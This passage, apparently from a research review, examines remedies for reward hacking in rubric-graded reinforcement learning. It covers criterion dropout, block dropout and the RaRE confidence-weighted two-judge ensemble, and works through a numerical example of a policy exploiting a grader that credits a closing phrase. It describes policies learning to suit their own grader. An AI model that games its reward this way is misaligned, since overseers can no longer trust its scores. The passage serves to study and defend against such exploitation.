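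Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric has three criteria that all require the answer to say that an elbow injury becomes rare after age five. If each is hidden independently half the time, all three are hidden in only 12.5% of steps. Block dropout, a variant, groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so all three are hidden in 50% of steps.

Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The largest gain comes from the later runs in the medical setting with repeated runs, where block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout scored 23.1. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout led 26.2 to 25.1.

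### Two judges and a filter

Another approach is to combine judges with different weaknesses. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, use two judges that each read the whole rubric and rate an answer from 1 to 5. Their method, RaRE, uses the probability that a judge assigns to each rating instead of only the rating it gives. From these probabilities it calculates an expected rating $E_j$ and a variance $V_j$ for judge $j$. The reward is a weighted average that favours the more confident judge:

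$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, while the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has an expected rating of 4 and a weight of 1, and the second has an expected rating of 3 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted rating is 3.67, so the reward is 0.73.

If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points), a filter then replaces the answer's reward with the average of the other rewards for that prompt. The answer's advantage becomes zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

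Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions for 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini scored the results on the English part of HealthBench. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade several of the policies.

| Source of the reward | GPT-4o-mini's score | GLM's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
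| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Same, with filter | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | – |
| Same, with filter | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Averaging alone didn't beat the better judge in either pair, but the filtered, confidence-weighted pair did, and it still beat the best single judge when GLM regraded the answers. GLM rated the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone about three points lower than GPT-4o-mini did, which suggests this policy had partly learned to suit its own grader.

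The filter seems to work mainly by removing answers that one judge marks too leniently. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those. One of the removed answers addressed whether others could overrule a girl who had refused to give bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear no, but the answer said that overruling her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

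The results depend heavily on the settings, however. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the score on a validation set was 33.1 without a filter, 36.5 with a threshold of 30%, and 23.5 with a threshold of 25%. Such a small change in threshold seems unlikely to do so much harm, so some of the difference may be variation between runs. The score with the filter was also low, at 29.5, when this pair's ratings had equal weights. On GPQA science questions, where the researchers trained each policy five times, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

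Running RaRE's judges on 6,400 answers cost $4.46, including $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Using the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and produced a score of 33.5.

These tests measure the final quality of the answers but not when exploitation starts, and three of the CHERRL shortcuts took more than 300 steps to appear. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an ensemble keeps any bias its members share. If both judges overrate markdown, their inflated ratings agree and don't trigger the filter.

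### What each method would do to a closing phrase

The following comparison is inferred from how the methods work, not from an experiment. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the grader wrongly credits one of them whenever an answer ends with "feel free to ask", which adds 0.1 to the score. One of eight answers to a prompt ends this way, and none of the eight deserves the credit. If the answers meet each of the other nine criteria about half the time, independently, their scores without the phrase have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The earlier GRPO formula then gives the phrase an average advantage of 0.57.

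With half the criteria hidden, the phrase adds nothing to the score in half the steps. In the other half, the biased criterion is one of five, so the phrase adds 0.2. The spread is also larger, about 0.20, and the advantage is 0.82. The average advantage over all steps is 0.41.

An ensemble that takes a plain average of two judges' scores cuts the bonus to 0.05 and the advantage to 0.29 if the second judge doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Averaging changes nothing if both judges make it.

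| Judges that credit the phrase | No remedy | Dropout | Average of two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original grader | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Every judge | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The disagreement filter wouldn't help in either case, because the scores differ by just 0.1 of the scale even when only one judge is affected. The filter would act on a bonus as large as CHERRL's 0.5, but only if just one judge gave it.

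When all eight answers are otherwise equally good, the advantage is 2.47 whatever the size of the bonus, as calculated earlier, so averaging with an unbiased judge doesn't reduce it. Dropout halves the average advantage to 1.24, because half the steps have no bonus.

Dropout still can't distinguish deserved credit from undeserved credit, so an answer that actually met the same criterion would lose just as much of its advantage. The phrase also isn't penalized when the criterion is hidden, so it should still spread, only more slowly. If the phrase raises the grader's scores on every criterion, hiding some of them can't remove the bonus.

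None of the four studies tests its remedy on an injected bias. CHERRL would need a small change to test dropout fairly, because it adds the bonus to the total score, where hiding criteria can't remove it. Experimenters could attach the bonus to a single criterion and train with and without dropout. For ensembles, they could inject the same bias into one judge and then into both. They would run each setting several times and compare the onset, the spread of the shortcut and the final clean reward. The runs should last well beyond 500 steps, because in shorter runs a remedy that only delays exploitation could look like one that prevents it.
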